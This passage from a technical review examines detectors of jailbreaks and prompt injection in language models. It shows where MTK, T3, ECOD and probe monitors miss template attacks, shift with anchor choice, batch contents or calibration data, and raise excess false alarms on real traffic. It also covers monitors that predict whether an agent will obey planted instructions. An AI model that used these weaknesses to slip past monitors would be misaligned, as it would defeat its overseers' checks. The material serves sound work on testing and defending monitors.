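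Suppose there is only one layer and the benign training prompts have ranks of 10, 29, 30, 31, 32 and 50. The first cut-off falls somewhere between 10 and 50. It has a 19/40 chance of falling below 29, which isolates the prompt at 10, and an 18/40 chance of falling above 32, which isolates the prompt at 50. It cannot isolate the prompt at 30. The forest therefore treats a rank of 10 as about as unusual as a rank of 50, even though a low rank means that few malicious anchors are nearby.

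This matters because some attacks have low ranks. Zhang and colleagues expected benign prompts to have low ranks and jailbreaks to have high ranks, at least in some layers. Tehabsim and colleagues found the opposite for one family of template attacks on three of the four models they tested (Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna). These attacks had fewer malicious anchors ahead of their nearest benign neighbours than benign prompts did, so they looked more benign by MTK's measure.

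The forest still gave these attacks higher scores than most benign prompts, with AUROCs of 0.942 on Llama-2, 0.918 on Llama-3 and 0.850 on Vicuna. Tehabsim and colleagues conclude that the forest detects departures from benign trajectories and its score does not simply rise with maliciousness. On the fourth model, Mistral, the template attacks had more malicious anchors nearby than benign prompts did, as Zhang and colleagues would have predicted.

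The formula also implies that adding a few examples of an attack to the malicious anchors could make the attack harder to detect at a given layer, even though adding many makes it easier. Suppose benign prompts have ranks between 25 and 35 at some layer and an attack has a rank of 8. An operator who learns of the attack adds 20 examples of it to the malicious anchors. If all 20 lie closer to new attacks of this kind than any benign anchor does, the new attacks' rank rises to 28, which is within the benign range. With 200 examples, it would rise to 208, far above that range.

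### Drawing the anchors again

Zhang and colleagues tested how the choice of anchors affects AUROC on Llama-2. The average over three kinds of attack rose from 0.838 with 200 anchors per class to 0.938 with 800, then fell to 0.906 with 1,600. With malicious anchors from PKU-SafeRLHF, AUROC was 0.929 when the benign anchors came from Dolly, which contains instructions written by people, and 0.818 when they came from UltraChat, which contains long conversations. A drop of 0.11 from changing only the benign anchors is large, although Zhang and colleagues describe performance as consistently strong across the sources, with a mean of 0.880.

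MTK's results on harmless prompts with alarming words also depend on the reference set. MTK flagged only 2 percent of these prompts at a threshold that flags 5 percent of ordinary benign prompts. But a quarter of its benign anchors, 200 in all, come from the same collection as the test prompts. Giving other detectors similar training examples usually reduced their false alarms too, but often made them miss more attacks. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that MTK's advantage comes mainly from its trajectories. Their comparison doesn't include MTK without the 200 anchors, however, so it doesn't show how much those anchors contribute.

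Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 different random seeds. Each seed fixes the program's random choices, including which anchors it draws, which prompts it uses for testing and how it grows the forest. AUROC over all attacks changed fairly little from run to run. They also measured detection rates for separate families of attack, at a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of benign prompts, but these were less stable. The share of template attacks that MTK caught on Mistral ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

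They then kept the test prompts and the forest fixed and redrew only the anchors. The share still ranged from 0 to 1, so changing the anchors alone could make MTK catch all of these prompts or none.

The AUROC can stay stable despite such a swing if the attacks have similar scores. Suppose all the attacks score 0.60. With one set of anchors, 4 percent of benign prompts score higher, so the AUROC is 0.96. A threshold that flags 5 percent of benign prompts lies just below 0.60, and the monitor catches every attack. With another set, 6 percent of benign prompts score higher. The AUROC is still 0.94, but the threshold is now above 0.60, so the monitor catches none of them.

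The template attacks do seem to be bunched in this way. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4 percent of them at an actual FPR of 5.4 percent and all of them at 7.6 percent. They may be bunched partly because all 500 test prompts in this family contain the same underlying request. But that doesn't explain why MTK misses them. When Tehabsim and colleagues applied the template to 850 requests, MTK still caught only 11.2 percent on Llama-2, 0.7 percent on Llama-3 and 1.8 percent on Vicuna.

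Detection rates varied when the anchors were redrawn, but they would also have varied with a different sample of test prompts, and the variation between sets of anchors was not consistently larger than this sampling uncertainty. Tehabsim and colleagues conclude that detection is sensitive to the anchors, but not that the anchors are always the largest source of variation. The effect can be extreme, as it was for Mistral, but for most model families it is harder to distinguish from ordinary noise.

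No draw of reference prompts covered every family well. In every evaluated run, MTK caught fewer than 20 percent of the prompts in at least one family that had 50 or more.

The seeds in the released code were unusually favourable. By mean AUROC, the released seed ranked second of 50 on Llama-2 and first on each of the other three models. A seed picked without regard to results would rank first on a given model only once in 50 times, so chance is unlikely to explain all four rankings. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about how the seeds were chosen. On Mistral, the released seed catches all the template attacks, while the median over the 50 seeds is 30.3 percent, so testing only the released version would make MTK look perfect against these attacks.

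Zhang and colleagues averaged their main results over three runs, and MTK's standard deviations were at most 0.006. That is surprisingly small if each run used new anchors, given how much AUROC changed in their test of anchor sources. If the runs reused the same anchors, the standard deviations don't show how much the results depend on them.

### Exchanging 200 anchors

Random redraws change many anchors at once, so they cannot show which change matters. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They replaced 200 of the 600 malicious anchors that came from PKU-SafeRLHF with anchors resembling the template attacks, keeping the same positions. They built the new anchors from prompts that do not appear in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 anchors with other ordinary prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. After each replacement, they refitted the forest and reset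 the threshold to the 5 percent target.

For each model, the table gives the detection rate for template attacks, followed by the mean rate for the other eleven families. Each figure is an average over three sets of anchors. The last two rows show results for variants of the template-like anchors.

| Replacement anchors | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 / 0.610 | 0.002 / 0.785 | 0.438 / 0.472 | 0.011 / 0.563 |
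| Ordinary (control) | 0.000 / 0.555 | 0.002 / 0.789 | 0.357 / 0.417 | 0.009 / 0.559 |
| Template-like | 0.706 / 0.564 | 1.000 / 0.727 | 0.324 / 0.095 | 1.000 / 0.492 |
| Template-like, shuffled | 0.670 / 0.570 | 1.000 / 0.728 | 0.339 / 0.120 | 1.000 / 0.447 |
| Template-like, random | 0.376 / 0.586 | 1.000 / 0.762 | 0.000 / 0.138 | 1.000 / 0.421 |

On Llama-3, detection of template attacks stayed at 0.002 with the control and rose to 1.000 with the template-like anchors. Mean detection for the other eleven families fell from 0.785 to 0.727. Vicuna showed the same pattern, but detection of the other families fell further in all three versions.

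On Llama-2, the control alone lowered the mean for the other families from 0.610 to 0.555, and the template-like anchors gave a mean no lower than the control's. The apparent loss comes from exchanging anchors at all, which again suggests that ordinary redraws affect the results.

For Mistral, detection of template attacks fell from 0.438 to 0.324, and the mean for the other families fell from 0.472 to 0.095. The first drop is weak evidence because the rate also fell to 0.357 under the control, and an average over three sets of anchors is very uncertain when the rate can swing between 0 and 1 from one set to the next. The second drop covers eleven families, appears in all three versions and is far larger than the change under the control.

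The losses may have occurred because the new anchors also lie close to some benign prompts, which would then get unusual trajectories and high scores. If this happened to 6 percent of benign prompts, a threshold that flags only 5 percent would have to rise into the range of their scores, and attacks with lower scores would go undetected. The forest also changes, because it is trained on benign trajectories that depend on the same malicious anchors. The experiment does not separate these effects, but either one would let anchors aimed at one family affect detection of all the others.

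Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on which attacks the operator expects. On Llama-3, compared with the control, it raises detection of template attacks by 0.998 and lowers mean detection across the other eleven families by 0.062. If all attacks are equally harmful and those eleven families are equally common, it catches more attacks overall when template attacks make up more than about 6 percent of the total. On Mistral, on these figures, it isn't worthwhile for any mix of attacks.

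Zhang and colleagues designed MTK to need no examples of jailbreaks, so that it could catch attacks its operators had never seen. After the exchange, a quarter of the malicious anchors resemble a known attack, so part of MTK's performance depends on its operators already knowing about that attack.

### Three badly formatted anchors

Some of the influence came from anchors that nobody had deliberately chosen. Three of the malicious anchors in the released Llama-2 version were PKU-SafeRLHF entries with formatting errors. Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that these three often appeared close to the template attacks in the sorted lists.

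Across 50 draws of the anchors, the AUROC for template attacks on Llama-2 rose with the number of badly formatted anchors in the draw. The Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two sets of values, was 0.83. To test whether the formatting errors were responsible, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced the badly formatted anchors with ordinary malicious ones. This lowered the AUROC, while replacing ordinary anchors had a much smaller effect.

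Three anchors out of 1,600 can matter because most anchors never affect a given prompt's rank. If three malicious anchors lie closer to a prompt than its ten nearest benign ones, they add 3 to a rank whose minimum is 5.5. In this case, MTK separated an attack from benign prompts partly because the attack resembled corrupted text, which has nothing to do with harm. Cleaning the dataset would have lowered the detector's AUROC for this family.

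The errors mainly affected how MTK ordered the prompts and do not explain why it caught so few template attacks at the 5 percent threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues showed the effect only on Llama-2.

### A separate reference set for each kind of attack

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives each known kind of attack its own reference and calibration sets, rather than putting all known attacks into one shared reference set. Its monitor checks a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm when the stream switches to a kind of attack that matches none of the known kinds.

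For each prompt, the monitor computes a Mahalanobis distance and a conformal p-value against every known kind of prompt. For each kind, it then averages $-\ln p$ over the last ten prompts. This average is about 1 when the prompts come from that kind and grows when they don't. The monitor takes the smallest average and raises an alarm if it stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

For example, suppose the known kinds are A and B, and the alarm threshold is 2. A stream from A might average 1.0 against A and 4.2 against B. The smaller value is 1.0, so the detector raises no alarm, although the prompts look very unusual compared with B. A stream from a new kind might average 3.5 against A and 4.2 against B. The smaller value, 3.5, exceeds the threshold, so the detector raises an alarm.

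Qian and colleagues held out each of eleven kinds of attack in turn, using four models. The monitor detected 45.8 percent of switches to the held-out kind, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8 percent. Neither gave a false alarm in 1,835 streams that came from a single known kind. Detection depended almost entirely on how poorly the new attack fitted the closest reference set, and the two had a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven kinds.

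They also added the monitor to MTK on Llama-2. In streams that switch to an unseen kind of attack, MTK alone stopped 39.7 percent of the attacks that had originally succeeded, while MTK with the accumulating version of the monitor stopped 49.7 percent. Once the accumulating version raises an alarm, it sends every later prompt in the stream to a stricter check.

Separate reference sets avoid one problem of the shared set, since adding examples of one attack doesn't change the p-values for the others. But the monitor still needs a benign reference population, because it assumes that every prompt in the stream is an attack. Ordinary questions would probably match none of the known attacks, so a stream of them could set off the same alarm as a new jailbreak.

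## Two detectors whose scores depend on the batch

On the quirky models, the researchers deliberately used the whole unlabelled test set to help compute each output's quantum entropy score. An operator can also let other cases affect a score without noticing. Some detectors appear to learn from reference data and then score new data, but they compare each case partly with the others in its batch.

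### ECOD

ECOD is a general outlier detector for tables of numbers. Li and Zhao's *Unsupervised Outlier Detection Using Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions (ECOD)* is the code for it in PyOD, a widely used Python library. For each column $j$ of the table, let $L_j(x)$ be the share of values at or below the record's value and $R_j(x)$ the share at or above it. The record's score is

$$s(x)=\sum_j\max\big(-\ln L_j(x),\,-\ln R_j(x)\big)$$

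so a value far out in either tail adds a lot. (The code also computes each column's skewness. If this is exactly zero, as it is for symmetric values, the code adds the two terms instead of taking the larger.) The shares come from a pool that joins the training data to every record in the current batch.

Suppose the data have one column, the training values are 1 to 9, and a new record has the value 20. Scored alone, the record is the only one of ten values at or above 20, so it scores $-\ln(1/10)\approx2.30$. If it is scored with nine ordinary records with values from 1 to 9, it scores $-\ln(1/19)\approx2.94$. If the nine others have values from 21 to 29, it scores $-\ln(10/19)\approx0.64$. PyOD sets its default threshold from the training scores, which it computes before there is any batch. Here the training values are symmetric, so the code adds both terms, and the training scores range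 from 1.18 to 2.20. The new record scores above all nine training records in the first two batches and below all nine in the third.

Youssef (2026), in *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks*, measured the effect on CICIDS2017, a collection of network traffic records that includes attacks. Youssef evaluated the same fitted model on the same 240,000 records each time and changed only the number of other records in the batch. Performance was measured by average precision, which is the share of flagged records that are real attacks, averaged over the thresholds at which each additional attack is caught. A random ranking of these records would score about 0.682.

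| Records in the batch | Average precision on the same 240,000 |
|---|---|
| 240,000 | 0.7582 |
| 300,000 | 0.7600 |
| 360,000 | 0.7621 |
| 480,000 | 0.7551 |

The figure rises and then falls, so no simple correction for batch size would work. The content of the batch also matters. When Youssef scored another set of 78,000 records in two batches of 240,000 that differed only in the remaining records, average precision changed from 0.844 to 0.852.

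These differences are small, but so are some of the gaps between detectors. In the study's main comparison, ECOD and a rival detector were 0.027 apart on one test set and 0.126 apart on another. When Youssef split the data at other points, the gap was sometimes below 0.01. Average precision may also understate the effect. It depends only on how the detector ranks the records, so it can stay almost the same while all the scores move relative to a fixed threshold. The study does not report how many records would be classified differently. A user reported the behaviour to PyOD's developers in 2022, and the issue is still open. Youssef concludes that published ECOD results are not comparable between studies that score different batches.

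### Trust the Typical

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a detector that compares test prompts with one another by design. T3 flags prompts that look unlike a corpus of safe ones, and it needs no harmful examples. It extends *Forte* (2024), a detector of unusual images. Three separate networks each turn a prompt into an embedding, a vector that represents the text's meaning. T3 uses these embeddings instead of the activations of the model it protects.

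For each network, T3 has $m$ safe reference prompts and $n$ test prompts. It draws a ball around each reference prompt that extends to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. It also draws a ball around each test prompt, but this one extends to the $k$-th nearest of the other test prompts. Every test prompt then gets four features:

| Feature | Value | Uses other test prompts? |
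|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt is inside any reference ball, otherwise 0 | No |
| Density | Number of reference balls containing the prompt, divided by $km$ | No |
| Recall | Share of reference prompts inside the prompt's own ball | Yes |
| Coverage | 1 if the prompt's own ball contains any reference prompt, otherwise 0 | Yes |

The three networks give twelve values per prompt. T3 learns which combinations of these values are normal for safe prompts, using either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which fits a boundary around the safe examples. It then scores a new prompt by how unusual its combination is.

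An example with $k=1$ shows how other test prompts can change a prompt's scores. Safe reference points lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a test prompt lies at 5. If the only other test prompt is at 12, the ball around 5 has a radius of 7 and contains all four safe points, so recall and coverage are 1. If a near-duplicate at 5.5 joins the batch, the radius shrinks to 0.5 and the ball contains no safe points, so recall and coverage are 0. Precision and density are 0 in both batches, because the reference balls have a radius of 1 and none reaches 5.

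Extra prompts can shrink a ball but never enlarge it. This helps T3 when an attacker sends many versions of one attack. It could also make harmless prompts look unusual if many people ask nearly the same question at once, for instance about breaking news.

### A single harmful prompt among safe ones

Recall and coverage account for most of T3's accuracy. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 with different subsets of its four features on four benchmarks and measured the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95 percent of harmful prompts. With precision and density alone, the rate was between 21 and 35 percent. With recall and coverage alone, it was at most 4 percent, and with all four, at most 2 percent.

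However, neither recall nor coverage can, by itself, distinguish a harmful prompt from a safe one if every other prompt in the batch is safe. Suppose the $m$ reference prompts and the $n-1$ other test prompts are independent draws from the same safe population. If we sort them by distance from the harmful prompt, every arrangement of reference and test prompts is equally likely, wherever the harmful prompt lies, because they all come from one population. Recall depends only on how many reference prompts come before the $k$-th test prompt, and coverage only on whether any do. Both features therefore have the same distribution as they would for a safe prompt. With $k=1$, for example, coverage is 1 with probability $m/(m+n-1)$ whether the prompt is harmful or safe.

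The two features help when harmful prompts are close to one another, as in the near-duplicate example. The benchmarks had many such prompts, with up to 10,000 from a single source. Harmful prompts are usually rare in real traffic, so T3 might have to rely mainly on precision and density there. Its false-positive rate could then be much closer to the 21 to 35 percent that precision and density gave on their own.

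### T3's results and its safe test prompts

T3 did best on toxic and hateful text. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, its false-positive rate was 2.0 percent when it caught 95 percent of the harmful examples. The rate for the next best system, a commercial classifier called Perspective API, was 51.7 percent. Perspective API did slightly better than T3 on Civil Comments, with 14.1 percent against 17.2 percent. T3 was much weaker on harmful requests and jailbreaks. Even the better of its two versions had a false-positive rate of 16 percent on AdvBench and between 45 and 81 percent on five other benchmarks.

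All these rates depend on which safe prompts T3 was tested on. Ganguly and colleagues took the reference prompts and the safe test prompts from the same public collections. Their main text lists Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, which contain instructions and conversations. An appendix adds Anthropic's hh-rlhf, which contains pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The preferred replies include a lot of toxic text, and T3 did no better than chance when they served as the safe set and the rejected replies as the harmful set.

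The harmful prompts came from other datasets, so T3 could partly succeed by recognising an unfamiliar source or subject. It had an AUROC of 0.996 on harmful coding requests, which Ganguly and colleagues present as evidence that T3 works in new domains without retraining. But the safe prompts in that test were the general mix, with no separate set of harmless coding requests, so a detector that flagged nearly everything about code could also have done well. The multilingual tests similarly lack a matching set of harmless prompts for each language.

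OR-Bench is a harder test of false alarms because its safe prompts resemble ones that models often refuse. One version of T3 had a false-positive rate of 22.2 percent on it, compared with 14.8 percent for Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text. T3's reference set for this test was 3,500 safe prompts from OR-Bench itself, so the result shows how T3 performs when the operator already has many examples of the difficult safe prompts. It does not show how T3 would treat those prompts if its reference set contained only ordinary instructions.

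### Batches in a running system

Ganguly and colleagues also built T3 into vLLM, a program that runs language models for many users at once. This version checks unfinished replies about every 20 tokens, in batches of 32, and can stop a reply that it flags as unsafe. For each batch, it first takes replies that are due for a check, then adds some that are nearly due or nearly finished. If there are still too few, it either waits or checks a smaller batch. The comparison set therefore depends on other users' requests and how quickly the server processes them.

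The published code outline passes only the texts in the current batch to the detector. If the detector applies the definitions of recall and coverage directly to those texts, batch size alone will change the features. For a safe prompt in a safe batch, expected recall is $k/n$. The same kind of sorting argument applies, because a reference prompt sorted with the $n-1$ other test prompts has a $k/n$ chance of being among the $k$ closest to the safe prompt.

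In the speed test, T3 had 1,000 safe reference texts. Ganguly and colleagues split the reference set into two halves when computing the features, so that no text counts as its own neighbour. With $k=1$ and two halves of 500, the ball around a safe text contains one reference text on average. If a batch of 32 replaces one half, the ball contains about 16. A detector fitted to the first pattern would score most safe texts as unusual. An operator could avoid this by fitting the detector on batches of the size used in deployment, but the scores would still depend on each batch's content. The vLLM experiment measured only speed. T3 added 1.5 percent to the running time for 500 prompts and 6 percent for 5,000.

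The software package for Forte, T3's predecessor, also takes its test cases as a list. One example in ICICLE's *Tutorials* for the package trains the detector on 800 normal images, then runs it on a list containing only anomalies. If the package treats that list as the test set, each anomaly has only other anomalies as test neighbours, which is favourable for recall and coverage.

### Learning from the batch with a guarantee

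A detector can use the test batch and still keep its statistical guarantee. The earlier proof for conformal p-values assumed that the operator fixes the scoring rule before looking at the calibration set or the new case. Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, describe a less restrictive condition from AdaDetect, a method that Marandon and colleagues published in 2024. AdaDetect has five steps:

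1. Split the benign reference data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Pool the calibration set with the test batch.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish the training set from the pool.
4. Score every case in the pool, and compute a conformal p-value for each test case from the calibration scores.
5. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values.

The pool includes any anomalies in the batch, so the classifier can learn what they look like. Training must ignore the order of the pool, so it must not use any information about which cases are for calibration and which are for testing.

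This is enough because swapping a benign test case with a calibration case leaves the pool unchanged. Training then produces the same classifier, and the two cases exchange scores. If the two cases are also exchangeable, the benign test case is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, as in the original proof. Its p-value is therefore valid even though the case helped train the classifier that scored it.

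The same reasoning suggests how to use the two batch-dependent detectors safely. An ECOD operator can put a separate benign calibration set into the same batch as the new records. The order of the records doesn't affect ECOD's scores, so conformal p-values from that batch are valid. P-values based on calibration scores from an earlier batch aren't guaranteed to be valid, because those scores come from a different pool. For T3, the operator would have to treat the calibration prompts as test prompts, so that they count as neighbours when T3 draws the balls.

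AdaDetect still has to divide the reference data between training and calibration, which leaves fewer examples for each. The full conformal method of Lee and colleagues uses all the reference data for both. It divides the test batch into blocks and trains one scoring rule per block. A block can contain a single case or the whole batch. Training each rule can use the entire batch, but it must ignore the order of the cases within the combined set of reference data and that block.

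The method replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 for a benign case, so a benign case has at most a 1 in 50 chance of reaching 50. A version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values controls the false discovery rate no matter how the e-values depend on one another. The method can therefore choose the best type of model for each test case, which could break the guarantee if it used p-values. Lee and colleagues also extend the method to handle a known distribution shift.

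These guarantees limit the false discovery rate, which is an average over possible reference sets and batches, so the same prompt can still get different verdicts in different batches. For example, AdaDetect's classifier could learn the wording of an attack from a batch containing 30 versions of it, then give a high score to a 31st version that it would have missed in a batch of otherwise ordinary prompts.

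The verdict on a prompt can change even if its own p-value stays the same. In the earlier Benjamini–Hochberg example, the procedure flagged three of five outputs, with p-values of 0.01, 0.045 and 0.05. If the third p-value were 0.50 instead, the procedure would flag only the first output and pass the second, whose p-value would still be 0.045.

An operator who wants to explain or reproduce a flag, perhaps after a user complains, therefore has to keep a record of the whole batch.

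## Alarm thresholds set on curated prompts and used on real traffic

ECOD and T3 can score the same case differently in different batches. A detector that scores each case separately avoids this problem, but its threshold still comes from a particular calibration set. Developers often calibrate on curated prompts, such as instructions that people wrote for a public dataset, then apply the threshold to whatever users type.

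### Why the guarantee fails

Suppose the scoring rule stays fixed. Let $P$ be the distribution of benign scores in the calibration population and $Q$ the distribution of benign scores in the monitored population. A threshold $\tau$ then gives a false-positive rate of

$$\mathrm{FPR}_Q(\tau)=\Pr_{S\sim Q}(S>\tau)$$

The false-alarm rate on real traffic is the share of benign monitored cases that score above the threshold. Calibration controls this share under the reference population $P$, where it may be much smaller. If benign cases tend to score higher in the monitored population than under $P$, new cases outrank the calibration cases too often for the conformal guarantee to hold.

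For example, if calibration scores follow a standard normal distribution, 5 percent of them exceed a threshold of 1.645. If monitored scores have the same spread but a mean of 0.5, 12.6 percent exceed it, and with a mean of 1, 26 percent do. The same shifts increase false alarms by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. At the 1 percent threshold, 2.326, they give rates of 3.4 and 9.2 percent, so the larger shift multiplies false alarms by about nine instead of five.

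The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ limits the damage. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of scores. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The argument in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), restated for alarms, has four steps and assumes that the new case is independent of the calibration set:

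1. Let $g(s)$ be the probability, over random calibration sets, that the threshold falls below $s$. A case with score $s$ raises an alarm with probability $g(s)$.
2. The average of $g$ under $P$ is the false-positive rate when the populations match, which is at most $\alpha$ for a conformal threshold.
3. The average of $g$ under $Q$ is the false-positive rate on the monitored population.
4. Because $g$ always lies between 0 and 1, its averages under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most the total variation distance. Hence

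$$\mathrm{FPR}_Q\le\alpha+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$$

The bound can be loose. For the normal scores above, a shift of 0.5 gives a distance of about 0.20 and a bound of 25 percent, twice the true rate.

An alarm depends only on whether a score is above a cut-off, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is enough to bound the change in its false-positive rate. This distance is the largest difference between the shares of the two populations above any one cut-off. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) notes that it is often much smaller than the total variation distance. For example, if the mean of normal scores stays at 0 but their standard deviation doubles, the true false-positive rate rises from 5 to 20.5 percent. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound is 21.1 percent, while the total variation bound is 37.3 percent. The two distances are equal when only the mean of normal scores changes.

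Both distances compare scores, so the guarantee holds in full even when two populations contain completely different text, provided the detector scores them alike. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) makes a similar point about its own, more general bound, and warns that a bound computed from the raw data could be much looser.

These bounds are more useful for explaining the failure than for preventing it, because an operator with enough benign scores from the monitored population to estimate either distance can instead count how many of those scores exceed the threshold.

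### From Dolly to ToxicChat and WildChat

In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, aiming for a 5 percent false-positive rate. They then applied those thresholds to 500 benign prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' messages.

They tested four detectors that use a model's internals. MTK ranks a prompt among benign and malicious anchors. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces (how the model's weights would change in training on it) with those of safe and unsafe examples. HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal. The fourth detector was a linear probe trained on MTK's anchors. They added windowed perplexity as a baseline. It measures how improbable stretches of the prompt are under a model, so it is high for strings of gibberish. The table gives the percentage of benign ToxicChat prompts that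 each method flagged.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

MTK's rate was 2.3 to 5.4 times the target. In the example with normal scores, a rate of 23.6 percent would correspond to a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations.

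Some of the excess could be chance, because a threshold set on only 200 prompts is imprecise. By the Beta distribution described earlier, the true rate varies across calibration sets of this size with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and testing on 500 prompts adds about one point of noise. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if Dolly and ToxicChat prompts were exchangeable, the measured rate would have a 95 percent chance of staying below about 9 percent. Sixteen of the 20 rates in the table are higher, and most remain above the bound after a correction for the number of combinations tested.

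MTK thresholds calibrated on ToxicChat subsets of the same size as the Dolly set gave fewer false alarms on ToxicChat than the Dolly threshold did, so the Dolly set's small size does not explain the gap.

MTK and the linear probe may have exceeded their budgets partly because 300 of their 800 benign reference prompts also come from Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues removed any overlapping prompts, but new Dolly prompts still resemble the reference set more than real users' messages do, so they get lower scores and pull the threshold down. This cannot be the full explanation, because windowed perplexity has no reference set and also exceeded its budget on every model.

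On WildChat, the Dolly thresholds gave false alarm rates above 5 percent in 19 of the 20 combinations; the exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6 percent. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak phrases changed these rates little, so a few mislabelled attacks probably did not cause the excess. However, WildChat's benign labels were assigned automatically, and subtler attacks may remain.

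### Fewer false alarms and fewer attacks caught

Recalibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts lowered MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2 and 5.4 percent. It also raised the threshold that attacks had to exceed. The table shows the percentage of attacks caught with each threshold, averaged over twelve families of attack.

| Detector | Llama-2, Dolly | Llama-2, ToxicChat | Llama-3, Dolly | Llama-3, ToxicChat |
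|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 96.5 | 57.0 | 93.3 | 74.2 |
| Linear probe | 95.4 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 68.3 |
| GradSafe | 77.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 | 64.6 |
| HiddenDetect | 62.0 | 48.8 | 13.1 | 8.5 |
| Windowed perplexity | 34.3 | 25.2 | 28.6 | 23.3 |

An operator could get the higher detection rates, from the Dolly thresholds, only by flagging far more than 5 percent of ordinary users. For HiddenDetect on Mistral, the Dolly threshold was instead too strict for ToxicChat, and recalibration raised detection from 3.7 to 9.4 percent.

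The choice of calibration set can affect whether a published result replicates. MTK's developers reported that it caught 95 percent of attacks from nanoGCG, a program that searches for suffixes that make a model comply. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on 42 of these attack prompts with Llama-2. It caught 92.9 percent with the Dolly threshold and 42.9 percent with the ToxicChat threshold. The developers say they themselves calibrated on ToxicChat, but their released code omits the procedure, so it can't be used to find out why the figures differ.

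Detectors miss even more attacks when the false-positive target is stricter. At a target of 1 percent on ToxicChat, MTK caught between 12.5 and 36.9 percent of attacks, depending on the model, and no internal detector averaged more than 41.6 percent.

### Moving between two sources of real traffic

Thresholds set on ToxicChat or WildChat transferred to the other collection better than thresholds set on Dolly did, but still imperfectly. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured a similar gap with larger samples. Karne set the thresholds of seven monitors, three of which read activations, to flag 1 percent of 10,000 benign WildChat prompts. The same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6 percent of benign prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations.

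The WildChat and LMSYS prompts had passed the same filters but differed in content. About 46 percent of the WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79 percent of the LMSYS prompts, and 28 percent of the LMSYS prompts contained markers where someone had removed personal information. Karne does not test whether either difference caused the gap.

Thresholds that met the 1 percent budget on LMSYS flagged only 0.2 to 0.5 percent of WildChat. To measure how this affected detection, Karne used 344 harmful requests that a model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. A linear activation probe missed 270 of them with WildChat thresholds and 326 with LMSYS thresholds.

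*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) reports a more extreme failure in language models trained to classify network traffic in one dataset and then applied to another. A conformal procedure gave each case a set of plausible labels, calibrated to omit the correct label at most 10 percent of the time. On the other dataset's traffic, the sets omitted the correct label every time in all 12 combinations tested. This happened even where the model's best guess was right for 78 percent of cases, so good accuracy did not protect against a badly placed threshold.

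Between 96 and 100 percent of those label sets were empty, which an operator could notice without knowing any correct labels. A monitor's overall flag rate can provide a similar warning. If attacks are rare, that rate is close to the false-positive rate, so a monitor that is allowed a 5 percent false-positive rate but flags 20 percent of traffic probably needs recalibration. A surge of real attacks would also raise the flag rate, so someone still has to read a sample of the flagged cases.

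### Prompts, attempts and whole tasks

Calibration data can also differ from monitored data in what counts as one case. AgentDojo is a test environment in which an AI agent reads messages or documents containing planted instructions. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (October 2026), Gao trained monitors to predict whether the agent would carry out such an instruction. One used only an activation from the agent's model, Qwen2.5-7B, another used only the visible text, and a third combined the two.

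Gao ran each case ten times and counted the case as a false alarm if any safe attempt scored above the threshold. For a 10 percent false-alarm budget, Gao took the highest safe score from each of 100 calibration cases and set the threshold at the fifth-highest of these scores. If the cases are independent and come from one population, this keeps the false-alarm rate below 8.9 percent with 95 percent confidence.

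On 75 new cases, the activation monitor raised 14 false alarms (18.7 percent) and the combined monitor raised 15 (20.0 percent). Gao calculated that the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be 0.17 percent if both sets of cases came from the same distribution. The two sets shared an agent and a kind of attack but had different user tasks, so even a split within one benchmark can break exchangeability. The text-only monitor also reached 20.0 percent, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to activations.

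Activation monitors stayed within the same 10 percent limit on false alarms on two other benchmarks, with rates of 2.0 and 8.7 percent. A fourth benchmark had too few calibration cases to set any threshold. On AgentDojo itself, a threshold set for a 5 percent limit gave no false alarms but detected only 2 of 38 unsafe attempts.

False-alarm rates also varied with the number of attempts. When Gao recalibrated the text-only and combined monitors for cases with one, three or five attempts, their rates were between 8.8 and 12.7 percent, much closer to the target than the 20.0 percent with ten attempts. Gao made this comparison after seeing the main results and had fewer cases to test at the smaller numbers of attempts.

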